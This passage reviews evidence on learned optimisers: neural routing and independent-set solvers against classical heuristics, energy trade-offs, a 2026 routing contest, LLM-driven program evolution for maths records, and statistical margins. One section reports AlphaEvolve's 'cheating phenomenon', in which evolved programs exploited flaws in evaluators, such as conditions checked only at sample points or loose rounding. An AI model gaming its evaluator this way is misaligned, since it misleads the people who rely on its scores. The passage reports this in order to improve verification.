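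The last column matters because the averages leave out failures. A solver failed if it ran out of memory, took more than ten hours on an instance, or returned a tour more than twice as long as the best known. Over all sizes, BQ averages 14.0% and random insertion 14.1%, but BQ's average covers only 164 instances. Of the 64 it failed on, 46 were among the 50 largest, where it did worst.

Whether a neural solver appears to beat classical methods can also depend on which ones it is compared with. On six vehicle routing instances with 10,000 or more customers, the neural method SIL averaged 7.4% above the best-known solutions, while the genetic search HGS, the usual baseline in neural papers, averaged 7.9%. A paper that compared only these two could report that learning had beaten a leading heuristic, but the classical method AILS-II, which neural papers rarely include, averaged 1.6%.

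Learning does help, though. L2R and the nearest-neighbour rule both extend a tour one city at a time, but over all 228 instances L2R's gap was 8.1%, compared with 25.9% for the nearest-neighbour rule. Ba and colleagues attribute the poor results to narrow training data rather than to a basic limit of neural networks. More varied training instances might therefore close part of the gap to LKH-3, but nobody has yet shown how much.

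### The independent-set dispute

The maximum independent set problem is to find the largest group of points in a graph with no line between any two of them. In 2022 a team at Amazon published a graph neural network for this and related problems. The neural network gives every point a value between 0 (left out) and 1 (chosen), and training adjusts its weights to minimise a loss. The loss subtracts 1 for each chosen point and adds a penalty P for each line with both ends chosen. If three points are joined in a row, choosing the two ends gives a loss of −2. With P = 2, choosing all three gives −3 + 4 = 1. The neural network trains from scratch on each instance, so the time to solve an instance is the time it takes to train on it.

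The team reported that its method "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and scales to millions of variables. For independent sets, the team compared it only with an approximation algorithm from 1992, which it ran on graphs of up to 500 nodes and whose running time grew like n^2.9.

*Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) compares the network with a much simpler greedy method. The method adds the point with the fewest remaining neighbours to its set, deletes that point and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until no points are left. The test graphs were random, with either three neighbours for every point or five for every point. On the graphs with five, the greedy sets were about 6% larger than the network's. On a million points, the greedy method was more than 10,000 times faster, running on a laptop.

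Unusually for this field, the comparison had a proven upper bound. With three neighbours per point, a large random graph almost certainly has no independent set with more than 45.537% of the points. For a million points, that gives the following sizes:

| Method | Share of the upper bound | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.947 | 431,000 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.984 | 448,000 |
| Belief propagation with reinforcement | 0.987 | 449,000 |
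| Optimum predicted by statistical physics | 0.990 | 451,000 |

The upper bound alone shows that annealing was within 1.6% of the optimum, without relying on the prediction in the last row, which is not a proof. Greedy was therefore easy to beat, and Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi proposed it as the minimum standard for any new method. *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (2022) criticised the Amazon team's results on the same grounds for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups with as many lines as possible between them.

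The Amazon team, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), objected in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse* that greedy methods naturally do well on sparse graphs, where each point has few neighbours, and that real networks are quite different from these random ones. They pointed to their own results on dense Max-Cut instances, which were typically within about 1% of the best classical results. They also improved their network by using a different type of layer and a penalty of 10 instead of 2. It then reached about 0.947 of the upper bound on graphs with three neighbours per point, level with greedy, but was still slightly behind on graphs with five.

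This reply shows that the approach can do better than the first network. But matching greedy doesn't support the claim to match or outperform existing solvers, because annealing and belief propagation do clearly better on the same graphs. The team also found that the network's running time on n points grows like n^0.8, against n^1.15 for greedy. At these rates, even if the network took only 100 times as long as greedy at a million points, it would not catch up until about 500 billion. The network's rate is also unlikely to hold that far. Any method has to process every point, so growth slower than n reflects spare capacity on the graphics processor, which eventually runs out.

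A further objection is that such networks use only local information. In a network with two layers, a point's value depends only on points at most two steps away. *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks* (2023) relates the dispute to theorems showing that, on large random graphs with many neighbours per point, local methods find sets only about half as large as the largest. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi note that no known fast algorithm does better than half on these graphs, so this limit doesn't distinguish neural methods from classical ones. But it makes these graphs a harder and more informative test than graphs with three or five neighbours per point.

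Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, tested newer methods under favourable conditions. Each learned solver trained for up to 96 hours on a powerful graphics processor, using 4,000 random graphs of the same type and size as the test graphs. The greedy algorithm and the learned solvers each kept the best of 20 attempts. ReduMIS, a leading classical heuristic, ran on a single processor thread for up to 24 hours. It combines local search with reductions, which shrink the graph by deciding the easy points first. For example, a point with only one neighbour can go into the set without reducing the size of the best possible set. The entries are average set sizes over eight graphs.

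| Points | Average neighbours | Greedy | ReduMIS | LwD (learned) | LTFT (learned) | DIFUSCO (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 297.0 | 303.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 55.4 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 451.9 | 493.1 | 473.3 | 449.0 | 413.4 |

ReduMIS had the best result in every row of the table, and its lead over the learned solvers grew on larger and denser graphs, where the Amazon team had expected neural networks to do well. LTFT's results were within about 2% of greedy's on the larger graphs. To find out why, Wu and colleagues rewrote each solution as a sequence of choices, and found that LTFT picked points in much the same way as the greedy rule. None of the learned solvers could handle 10,000 points within the limits, while ReduMIS could handle a million. Nearly all the methods, including greedy, tied on real networks because the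 available data sets were easy.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, built new sets of hard random instances and found that classical algorithms still outperform graph networks. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi are on that team, so this isn't independent confirmation. *Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization* (2026) found that unadjusted graph networks do worse than sensible traditional algorithms on Max-Cut. A network modelled on a classical message-passing method did about as well as simulated annealing with the same resources. It was trained on graphs with 512 points and performed as well on considerably larger ones.

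*Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that a learned solver has now beaten the package that includes ReduMIS on random graphs with 700 to 800 points, when the solver makes many attempts per graph. It needs much more computation than the other learned methods, though, and sampling methods that involve no learning found slightly larger sets. Long search seems to matter more than learning on these graphs. Baselines have also improved. *Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set* (2026) compares its network with a greedy method, ReduMIS and an exact solver, which is a much harder test than the one in the 2022 paper.

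### Energy for training and energy for search

Even a network that loses on quality could be worth using if it is cheaper to run. A neural solver uses a lot of energy once, in training, and then little for each instance, while a heuristic searches afresh every time. Afifi calculated how many instances a neural solver must handle before it has saved as much energy as its training used:

instances needed = training energy ÷ (heuristic's energy per instance − network's energy per instance).

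The calculation is valid only if both methods meet the same quality requirement. In Afifi's vehicle routing study, the average gap and the 95th-percentile gap both had to be under 5%, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. The study measured gaps against the best route from three separate runs of HGS, so these gaps too are relative to a heuristic's results.

For 50 customers, training one network on a workstation took 4.62 million joules, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. The network then used 6.60 joules per instance, compared with 40.69 for HGS running for 10 seconds per instance. This saving offsets the training energy after about 135,500 instances. For 100 customers, the same network at ordinary numerical precision used more energy per instance than HGS, so it could never offset its training energy. At a lower precision, which still met the quality requirement, it did so after about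 1.05 million instances.

HGS needed less than 10 seconds. Afifi used 256 separate instances to find the search that met the 5% requirement with the least computation, then tested it on 512 new ones.

| Joules per instance on the workstation | 50 customers | 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| HGS, 10 seconds | 40.69 | 40.74 |
| Network, best of many routes | 6.60 | 14.09 (lower precision) |
| HGS, 10 or 30 iterations | 0.184 | 1.025 |

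The short search used about a thirty-sixth of the network's energy for 50 customers and about a fourteenth for 100. No neural solver that met the requirement used less energy than the short search, so none could make up for the energy used in training, however many instances it solved. The same was true on a second machine. Compared with the 10-second search, the energy saved on that machine exceeded the training energy after only about 23,200 instances with 50 customers, partly because the measurement included the idle graphics processor's energy in HGS's total.

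The outcome depends on the quality requirement. Letting the network build a single route saves energy but failed the 5% test. At 10%, one such network passed for 100 customers and used less energy than even a short search, but it would need to solve about 103 million instances to offset the energy used to train it. Regular retraining makes this harder. A firm that retrains the 50-customer network after every 100,000 instances uses 46 joules of training energy per instance, more than the 34 joules it saves compared with the 10-second search.

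The study covers two small sizes, one kind of random instance and two related networks, so its results don't give a general ranking of neural and classical methods. It also leaves out the energy used for driving. If a van burns 10 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres, one extra kilometre uses about 3.6 million joules, as much as 88,000 ten-second searches. So a delivery firm should choose its solver mainly by how short the routes are, and a 5% tolerance is probably too loose for that purpose.

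### The 2026 routing contest

CVRPLib ran a contest from 12 January to 11 February 2026 on 100 new vehicle routing instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. The organisers invited teams to use learned methods to find solutions beyond the reach of classical techniques. A team earned a point for each day it held the record on an instance, plus five for holding it at the end, and could use unlimited computing.

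Nineteen teams entered and submitted 1,932 improved solutions, according to Queiroga and colleagues. Only six teams held a record at the end.

| Team | Final records | Method | Computing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptVerse-CityU | 51 | AILS-II with parts evolved by a language model, plus HGS-CVRP and FILO2 | 117 processor-years |
| TQrouting | 27 | Machine learning to split up instances, with genetic and local search | no total |
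| AILSII+ | 8 | AILS-II, rewritten in C and retuned | about 20 experiments, some lasting 15 days |
| Sub-Appro | 6 | AILS-II with one part evolved by a language model | no final report |
| AILS-HGS | 4 | AILS-II followed by HGS-CVRP on parts of the instance | 239 processor-hours |
| Galileo | 3 | A parallel version of FILO2 | cloud budget of up to 10,000 dollars |

OptVerse-CityU, a team from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, won with 1,800 points, about twice as many as TQrouting. The team ran many variants of AILS-II in parallel, and most of them occasionally restarted from the best solution any had found. AILS-II repeatedly removes some customers from the routes, reinserts them, improves the result and then keeps or rejects it. The team used program evolution to rewrite the rules for which customers to remove, how much to disturb the routes and when to accept a change.

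So the winning method was a classical heuristic with machine-written parts. None of the six teams described a network that builds whole routes by itself, as BQ and ICAM do. Such networks were probably too far behind to compete. In Ba and colleagues' tests on vehicle routing instances of this size, every neural solver averaged at least 7% above the best-known solutions, while the largest improvement to any record in the contest was 0.42%.

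The contest rewarded improvements of a fraction of a percent, however long they took to find, which suits methods that search for weeks. Learned methods have done better when answers must come quickly. Queiroga and colleagues mention strong results for hybrids of learning and heuristics under short time limits, and a learned method won a 2022 competition on routing problems in which orders arrive during the day.

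The results also don't show how much the language model contributed. OptVerse-CityU used about 4,300 times as much processor time as AILS-HGS, a one-person team, and finished with about 13 times as many records. Some of its lead must come from the extra computing. To separate that from the language model's contribution, someone would have to run the unmodified AILS-II for 117 processor-years on the same instances, with the same sharing of solutions, and count the records it finds.

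## Checking records found by program evolution

The team that won the 2026 routing contest used a language model to rewrite parts of a heuristic. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve apply the same idea to open problems in mathematics, where the result is usually an object such as a packing or a set of points. Anyone can check such an object, so these records are among the easiest AI results to confirm. It is harder to determine how close they are to the optimum, or how much the evolutionary search contributed.

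### Evolving a priority function

FunSearch became known in 2023 for a result on *cap sets*, which are made of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in each position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given n. Mathematicians know the maximum size for n up to 6, and for n = 6 it is 112.

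FunSearch does not write out the collection. It evolves a short Python function that gives each list a priority. A fixed program, written by people, takes the lists from the highest priority to the lowest and keeps each one that does not complete a line. The loop runs as follows:

1. Start with a function that gives every list the same priority. If dictionary order breaks the ties, the fixed program keeps exactly the lists made of 0s and 1s, because any list with a 2 in it completes a line with two lists already kept. That gives 8 lists for three digits, where the optimum is 9, and 256 for eight digits.
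2. Run the function and count the lists kept. This count is the score. Discard functions that crash or take too long.
3. Put some of the high-scoring functions into a prompt and ask the language model for a better one.
4. Score the new function, add it to the population and go back to step 3.

For eight digits, FunSearch reached 512 lists, twice as many as the constant function finds. The previous record was 496.

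*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains why it can help to search among programs. Many of the best objects in mathematics have short descriptions, while the mediocre ones where a direct search gets stuck often have none. A search over short programs therefore tends towards structured objects. It also tries far fewer candidates, because calling a language model takes much more computation than adding one list to a collection.

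AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, relaxes most of FunSearch's limits. FunSearch evolves one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, requires each evaluation to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, and uses millions of outputs from a small language model. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, can run evaluations for hours on many machines, and needs only thousands of outputs from stronger models.

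### Evolving the search itself

For most of its mathematical records, AlphaEvolve ran in what its developers call *search mode*. Each program in the population is a heuristic that looks for a good construction. The evaluator gives it a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best construction it finds. If checking one candidate takes ten microseconds, a program written in a single call to the language model can check ten million candidates in that time.

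Each heuristic receives the best construction found so far and tries to improve it. Early in a run, heuristics that make large changes score well, and later ones mostly refine details. Rerunning only the last program may therefore fail to reproduce the record, because much of the improvement came from earlier programs. Saving the construction as well as the code lets others check the record.

AlphaEvolve also has a *generalizer mode*, in which one program must produce a construction for every size of a problem. One example is the search for the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The points lie in a p × p × p grid that wraps around at the edges, where p is prime. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a rule that uses at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, which is 53 of the 125 points when p is 5.

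Scores for several primes do not prove that the rule works for other primes. Google's reasoning system Deep Think wrote a general proof for this rule, and another system, AlphaProof, turned it into a proof that Lean could check. The proofs for similar rules in four and five dimensions were harder, and people had to check them by hand.

### One side of the answer

A construction that passes an exact check proves a bound in one direction. The *kissing number* in a given dimension is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. An arrangement of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions proves that the kissing number there is at least 604, but it does not show whether 605 would fit.

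For each of the six problems, the table gives a proven limit on how good any solution can be. The last column gives the gap between that limit and the latest value.

| Problem | Best before | Program evolution | Latest | Proven limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 complex matrices (fewest multiplications) | 49 | 48 | 48 | at least 29 | 40% |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (most spheres) | 592 | 593 | 604 | at most 868 | 44% |
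| Cap set with eight digits (most lists) | 496 | 512 | none known | at most 1,008 | 97% |
| 26 circles in a square (largest total radius) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | at most 2.717 | 3.1% |
| 16 points in the plane (smallest squared distance ratio) | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | at least 10.83 | 16% |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (smallest share) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 | at least 0.379005 | 0.5% |

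FunSearch set the cap set record, and AlphaEvolve set the other five. Later work improved four of AlphaEvolve's five records, and nobody has proved any of the six latest values optimal.

In the fifth row, the ratio is the largest distance between any two of the points divided by the smallest, and the table gives its square. In the last row, the numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two sets of equal size. Each whole number k then has a count, which is the number of pairs in which the number from the first set exceeds the number from the second by k. The aim is to minimise the largest count as a share of n when n is large.

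Some of the limits come from short arguments, and tighter limits may exist. For cap sets, there are nine ways to fix the first two digits of a list, and each leaves a six-digit problem with at most 112 lists, so the total cannot exceed 9 × 112 = 1,008. For the 16 points, if the smallest distance is 1 and the largest is D, an inequality that Norman Oler proved in 1961 implies that at most 0.907D² + 1.571D + 1 points can fit. With 16 points, D must be at least 3.29, so the squared ratio must be at least 10.83.

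The latest overlap value is known to be within 0.5% of the optimum. The cap set of 512 lists may well be optimal, but it is only known to contain at least half of the largest possible number of lists.

### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In 11 dimensions, the record stood at 582 for about 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University, raised it to 592 and also set records in dimensions 10 and 14, according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*. AlphaEvolve raised the 11-dimensional record to 593 in May 2025.

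That record lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents submit solutions, see one another's best results and discuss them. One agent submitted an arrangement of 594 spheres with small overlaps. Another noticed that the platform's score, a sum of overlaps, was hard to optimise, and replaced it with a smooth sum of squares. This reduced the error from about 10^−10 to 10^−50. The coordinates then turned out to be close to a pattern in which the spheres' relative positions are given by whole numbers, and rounding to that pattern made the arrangement exact.

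The researchers then ran agents that continued from this result. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all shared 496 vectors, which suggested a hidden structure, and a search for more structured arrangements reached 604 spheres. In September 2026, *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026) still gave 604 as the record.

### Matrix multiplication and the kind of number

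In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice to 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 but uses complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives a method that also takes 48 and does not need complex numbers.

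The record depends on the kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* notes that AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A claim of "the fewest multiplications" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which numbers the method works for.

The limit of 29 in the table comes from the general formula 2n² − n + 1 in *Inner Rank and Lower Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* (2017), which mentions that stronger limits exist for very small matrices. Even for 3×3 matrices, the smallest number of multiplications is known only to lie between 19 and 23 (*Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields*, 2026), and the method with 23 dates from 1976. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the best possible for 4×4 matrices. This is an informed guess,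 since the proven limits would allow a much lower number.

### Off-the-shelf solvers

General-purpose software could match some of AlphaEvolve's geometric records. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote three of AlphaEvolve's problems as ordinary optimisation models and gave them to the unmodified solvers FICO Xpress and SCIP.

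Scaling the whole arrangement of 16 points doesn't change the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest, so the team fixed the smallest distance at 1 and minimised the square of the largest. This avoids square roots and makes the objective a single variable instead of a fraction. The model has 32 coordinates, one variable for the largest squared distance, and two constraints for each of the 120 pairs of points.

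| Problem | Earlier record | Solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points in the plane, squared ratio (lower is better) | 12.88927 (AlphaEvolve) | 12.88924 |
| 14 points in space, squared ratio (lower is better) | 4.16585 (AlphaEvolve) | 4.16578 |
| 29 points in the plane, squared ratio (lower is better) | 25.929 (earlier methods) | 25.92460 |
| 32 circles in a square, total radius (higher is better) | 2.93794 (AlphaEvolve) | 2.93957 |

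The improvement is about 0.0002% for 16 points and 0.06% for 32 circles. Differences this small hardly matter in practice, but they prove that AlphaEvolve's values were not optimal. They also cast doubt on whether these problems needed a new kind of search. Two of the five team members work for the company that sells Xpress, but this doesn't affect the records, since anyone can check the coordinates.

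The solvers had some advantages, because the team could choose problems with compact models and knew which values to beat. A similar model for an arrangement of 593 spheres in the 11-dimensional kissing number problem would be much larger, with 6,523 coordinates and 175,528 pairs of spheres. The solvers' packing of 32 circles still falls short of the area bound.

### Ten records for 28 dollars

In September 2026 Wes Sander beat ten of Packomania's circle-packing records using a home computer. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a loop of about 400 lines of Python in which Claude Fable 5.1 repeatedly rewrote a program for packing circles of any sizes into a square. The records are for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, and the new packings are 2.4% to 5.4% better. Using the language model cost $27.72.

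But the starting program, a simple solver that tries many random arrangements, beat all ten records before the model had written anything. The total over all 12 packings in the experiment rose from 59.39 with the starting program to 59.98 at the end. Even if the starting program had already matched the records for the other two packings, at least three quarters of the gain over the old records came from it. Nearly all of the model's contribution came from the first five rewrites, which cost $4.96. The remaining $22.76 raised the total by only 0.02.

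The old records were weak, and a reader could have noticed this without running any software. The record for 101 circles was 5.164, but the record for 102 was only 5.055. Any packing of 101 circles has gaps, so adding a tiny circle to the record packing of 101 gives a packing of 102 that beats the old record. The old records for 103, 105 and 106 circles were also below the one for 101, so four of the ten records could have been beaten by adding tiny circles.

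An upper bound would have revealed the same weakness. The six-sided-cell argument limits the total for 114 circles to about 5.737, which is 7.5% above the old record of 5.337 and 2.0% above Sander's 5.624. For 26 and 32 circles, the two sizes in the experiment that other people had studied closely, the loop only matched the records or came within a millionth of them.

### Random sampling with the same budget

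To test whether evolutionary search helps, one has to remove it and keep everything else the same. AlphaEvolve is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues tested the open-source ShinkaEvolve. They gave it and their two simple baselines, independent sampling and sequential sampling in batches, a budget of $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with similar prompts. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when prompting for new ones.

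The table shows six of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve's values are for reference, since its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points in a triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
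| 16 points (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might have reversed some of these results. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery helps on this budget, but it doesn't show that sequential sampling is better. Independent sampling did worse against ShinkaEvolve, with two wins, two ties and five losses.

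Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the results depend mainly on how people formulate the problem and what knowledge they put into the prompt. Two examples are their reformulated uncertainty inequality and circle packing. Once the centres of the circles are fixed, finding the best radii is a linear program, because each constraint only requires two radii to add up to no more than a known distance. A search can therefore choose just the 52 coordinates of the centres instead of all 78 coordinates and radii. When the prompt included a function that finds the radii this way, independent sampling reached 2.63598, the best value in the table, in 1,000 programs.

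The kissing number is the main exception. All three $20 methods fell far below both AlphaEvolve's 593 and the 582 that people had reached decades earlier. The baselines' value of 438 is the number of contacts in the best known lattice arrangement in 11 dimensions, so they probably rebuilt that arrangement. A run that started from Ganzhinov's 592 vectors or used a smoother score might have done much better, and a larger budget might also have helped. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that simple sampling could have found 593.

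### The case for scale

The AlphaEvolve team claims that the system saves time, which is a different claim from the one that Gideoni and colleagues tested. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports results on 67 problems, which usually took no more than a few hours each to set up. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. The team accepts that specialists could probably have found some of the improvements with traditional methods, but argues that they would have needed much more time for each problem.

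The paper's own experiments also support Gideoni and colleagues on the value of human knowledge. One problem asks for a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, with the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers every difference up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this on its own, but it reached 2.6390 after the team showed it code for a classical family of such sets. On another problem, AlphaEvolve found a better construction after being told only that one existed.

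The paper reports that experts in a subject always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. On one simple problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small language model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model failed on a harder problem. Cheap repeated attempts may therefore be enough for easy problems, while hard ones need better models, more computing or more expert help.

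Both arguments can be right. Combining a language model with an automatic evaluator saves time on each problem, but the simple baselines do this too. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they run more easily in parallel. The scale argument therefore supports program search in general, but does not show that it works because it chooses high-scoring parents. A direct test would run AlphaEvolve on the kissing number twice with its usual budget, once with its normal selection step and once with random selection. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence supports the claim that AlphaEvolve found 593 with the formulations and hints that people gave it.

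### Scores that exploit the evaluator

An evolutionary search keeps any candidate the evaluator scores highly, including those that exploit mistakes in the evaluator. The AlphaEvolve team saw this repeatedly and called it a "cheating phenomenon". One common cause was an evaluator that tested a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at every one of these points, so it passes, although it is negative on half the interval and falls to −1 at 0.05. If the evaluator also estimates the function's average from the same points, it gets 1, but the true average is 0.

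AlphaEvolve also got impossibly good scores on the first problem the team tried. The team let it propose any function and estimated the required integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a very irregular function that the numerical method handled badly. The team later used functions that are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. Their integrals can be computed exactly, so a function's behaviour between sample points can't inflate its score.

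Rounding can cause the same problem. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote EinsteinArena's evaluator for the kissing number after launch because ordinary computer arithmetic could not separate valid arrangements from invalid ones. The evaluator now works with 80 digits. In the 26-dimensional arrangement that Takhanov and Yun found, some pairs of spheres are so close that the number to check is 0.49999998, and the limit is 0.5. A calculation in single precision, which keeps about seven digits, could not reliably show which side of the limit such a pair is on.

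Small violations are easy to repair in some problems. If circles in a packing overlap by up to two billionths, shrinking every radius by one billionth removes the overlaps and lowers the sum of the radii for 26 circles by only 0.000000026. The spheres in the kissing problem all have the same fixed size, so they can't be shrunk. Checking those arrangements requires exact coordinates, or a proof that a valid arrangement exists close to the approximate one.

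### A checking procedure

Someone who receives a record from program evolution can check it in seven steps:

1. Write the claim out in full, including the direction of the bound, the kind of numbers allowed and any scaling. The value 12.88923 for 16 points, for example, is a squared ratio, and the ratio itself is about 3.59.
2. Obtain the construction, such as the coordinates or the list of vectors, as well as the program that found it.
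3. Write a new checker from the definition of the problem, without reading the original evaluator. Test it on a known valid construction and on a slightly damaged copy, which it should reject.
4. Run the checker in exact arithmetic, or use interval arithmetic and allow no violations. For 604 spheres it must check 182,106 pairs. For a 512-list cap set, it goes through 130,816 pairs and confirms that the one list that would complete each line is missing.
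5. Compare the score with proven limits. A reported total above 2.717 for 26 circles must be a mistake, because no valid packing can reach it.
6. Look for any condition that the original evaluator only sampled or rounded, and prove that it holds everywhere.
7. Search for earlier records, and write down the date of the search.

Step 3 matters because running the same evaluator again repeats its mistakes. Berthold and colleagues checked their solutions with AlphaEvolve's own validation code, which makes the comparison fair, but an error in that code would have affected both sets of results. Sander used a checker that shares no code with the solver, and Packomania then accepted the packings separately. Yang and colleagues reduced each of their 19 new kissing records to a finite list of conditions that other people can check with exact arithmetic.

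### Searching for earlier records

A search for earlier records has to cover methods that describe the same result in other terms. AlphaEvolve's first paper said that, for 56 years, nobody had found a method with fewer than 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices over ordinary or complex numbers. A forum post, MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, points out that a formula from 1968 by Shmuel Winograd already needed only 48. It relies on the identity

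x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries of the result needs two products of the first kind, which makes 32. The products x₁x₂ depend only on the rows of the first matrix and the products y₁y₂ only on the columns of the second, so each set needs eight multiplications, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48.

AlphaEvolve's method is still new, because Winograd's identity requires that x₂y₂ equal y₂x₂, which is true for numbers but not generally for matrices. A method without this requirement can be applied repeatedly by treating a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of smaller ones. With 48 multiplications at each step, this takes about n^2.792 multiplications for large n, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. So 48 was a record only for methods without this requirement, a condition that the phrase "the fewest multiplications" omits.

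Even specialists can miss recent work. Bianchi and colleagues list 12.889230 for the 16 points as a new record from EinsteinArena, which opened in March 2026, and compare it with AlphaEvolve's 12.889266. But Berthold and colleagues had published 12.88924 in January, and Gideoni and colleagues 12.88923 in February. Berthold and colleagues rounded their values up, so all three figures are consistent with a single value just above 12.88923, and EinsteinArena's agents had probably rediscovered a known arrangement.

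The date of the comparison matters because records can now be broken within weeks. In 25 dimensions, Takhanov and Yun raised the kissing record from 197,056 to 197,058 in September 2026. By the time Yang and colleagues published their record of 197,580 later that month, the previous best was 197,579. They listed the dates, from 24 to 27 September, when they looked up each earlier value, so readers can tell which records they had beaten.

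## What test results support beyond the tasks tested

Checking a record solution, such as a packing, settles a question about that one object. Most claims about optimisers extend to tasks that nobody has tested, such as the claim that a solver will plan good routes next year or that an agent can answer most questions of some kind. Statistics can support such a claim if the tested tasks are a random sample of the tasks of interest and nobody used the same sample to choose the optimiser.

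### How far a random sample reaches

Suppose a delivery firm draws 100 problems at random from a log of thousands of past planning problems. A run counts as a success if its route is within 2% of the best-known solution, and 80 runs succeed. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 theorem, limits how far that 80% is likely to be from the success rate over the whole log. For n independent tests with scores between 0 and 1, the average differs from the true average by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% gives t = √(ln 40/(2n)).

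| Random tests | Margin with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 25 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |

The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is between 66% and 94%. An exact calculation for successes and failures narrows this range to 71% to 87%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the log or on how the solver works, so it covers a neural network as well as a handwritten rule. But it covers only the log, and applying it to next year's problems requires the separate assumption that they will resemble last year's.

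A perfect test record doesn't rule out failures. The 3/n rule for agreeing runs also applies here, so a firm that has seen no failures in 300 random trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a firm that plans 100 routes a day would average one failure a day.

The scores must also have a fixed range, which percentage gaps lack because a bad tour can be many times longer than the best one. Suppose a solver has a gap of 1% on 999 instances in 1,000 and 500% on the remaining one. Its true average gap is about 1.5%, but 100 random tests will miss the bad case about 90% of the time and give an average of 1%. Counting how often the gap stays below a chosen limit avoids this problem, because each test then scores 0 or 1.

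### Tuning on a sample

The margin grows if the firm uses the same 100 instances to choose between versions of a solver. For 50 versions fixed in advance, a margin that holds for all of them at once is 19.5 points instead of 14. *Data-driven algorithm design*, a branch of theory that Gupta and Roughgarden started in 2016, shows that guarantees are also possible for many heuristics with a continuous setting, even though such heuristics have infinitely many versions.

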